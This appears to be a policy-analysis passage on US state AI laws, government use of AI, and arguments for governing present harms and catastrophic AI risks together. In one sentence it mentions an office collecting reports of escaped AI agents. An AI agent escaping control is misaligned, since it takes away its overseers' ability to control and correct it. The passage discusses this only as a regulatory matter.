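The American laws are weakest at limiting government use of AI. SB 315 and California's auditor laws concentrate on companies, so they would do little to stop a tax agency from using AI to audit the government's opponents. Barak thinks existing law doesn't yet account for what AI lets governments do, such as identifying anonymous people or making serious decisions in bulk.

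Colorado narrowed its law on present-day AI harms before it took effect. The 2024 act, the first comprehensive state AI law, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state replaced it in May 2026. From January 2027, the new law will require companies to explain adverse decisions and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who doesn't defer to the software. The review addresses automation bias, but the person harmed has to complain to get it.

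California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical laws on catastrophic AI risk, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A national standard that only copied these laws would leave most present-day harms to other laws. Several bills pending in Congress would require audits and incident reports, according to Tam in *United States*.

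### Proposals to reconcile the camps

Several philosophers and AI researchers have tried to reconcile present and future concerns about AI. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that decisions about technology today can severely limit the choices people have later. One example is a tax agency that has lost everyone able to work without AI. Price quotes Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh to support governing present and future risks together.

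He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks those limits are a reason to plan jointly, because specialists working separately may use both inefficiently. He cites Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who made similar points in 2023. The argument is strongest where one institution can do both jobs. For example, one office could collect reports of chatbot-related deaths and of escaped AI agents, with the same staff checking the facts and protecting whistleblowers.

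The case for addressing future dangers and present harms together is weaker where they require different expertise. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen takes biologists, while testing whether hiring software discriminates takes statisticians and employment lawyers. If a regulator can hire only ten more experts, joint planning can help it choose, but hiring more for one task still leaves fewer for the other. The two camps also compete for money when a foundation has to choose between their proposals, even if both would benefit from a larger total.

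Other interests can delay the work of both camps. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems largely to simplify the rules and give companies longer to prepare, so concern about extinction is a poor explanation for the delay.

Competition for time in Congress may soon become more direct. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, has asked the incoming Democratic majority for privacy laws, mandatory testing of AI for risks and efficiency rules for data centres. A single bill covering all three could attract supporters from both camps, but opponents of any one part would have a reason to block the rest. Separate bills would avoid that, but each would need its own hearings and votes, and the signature of a president who has preferred voluntary commitments.
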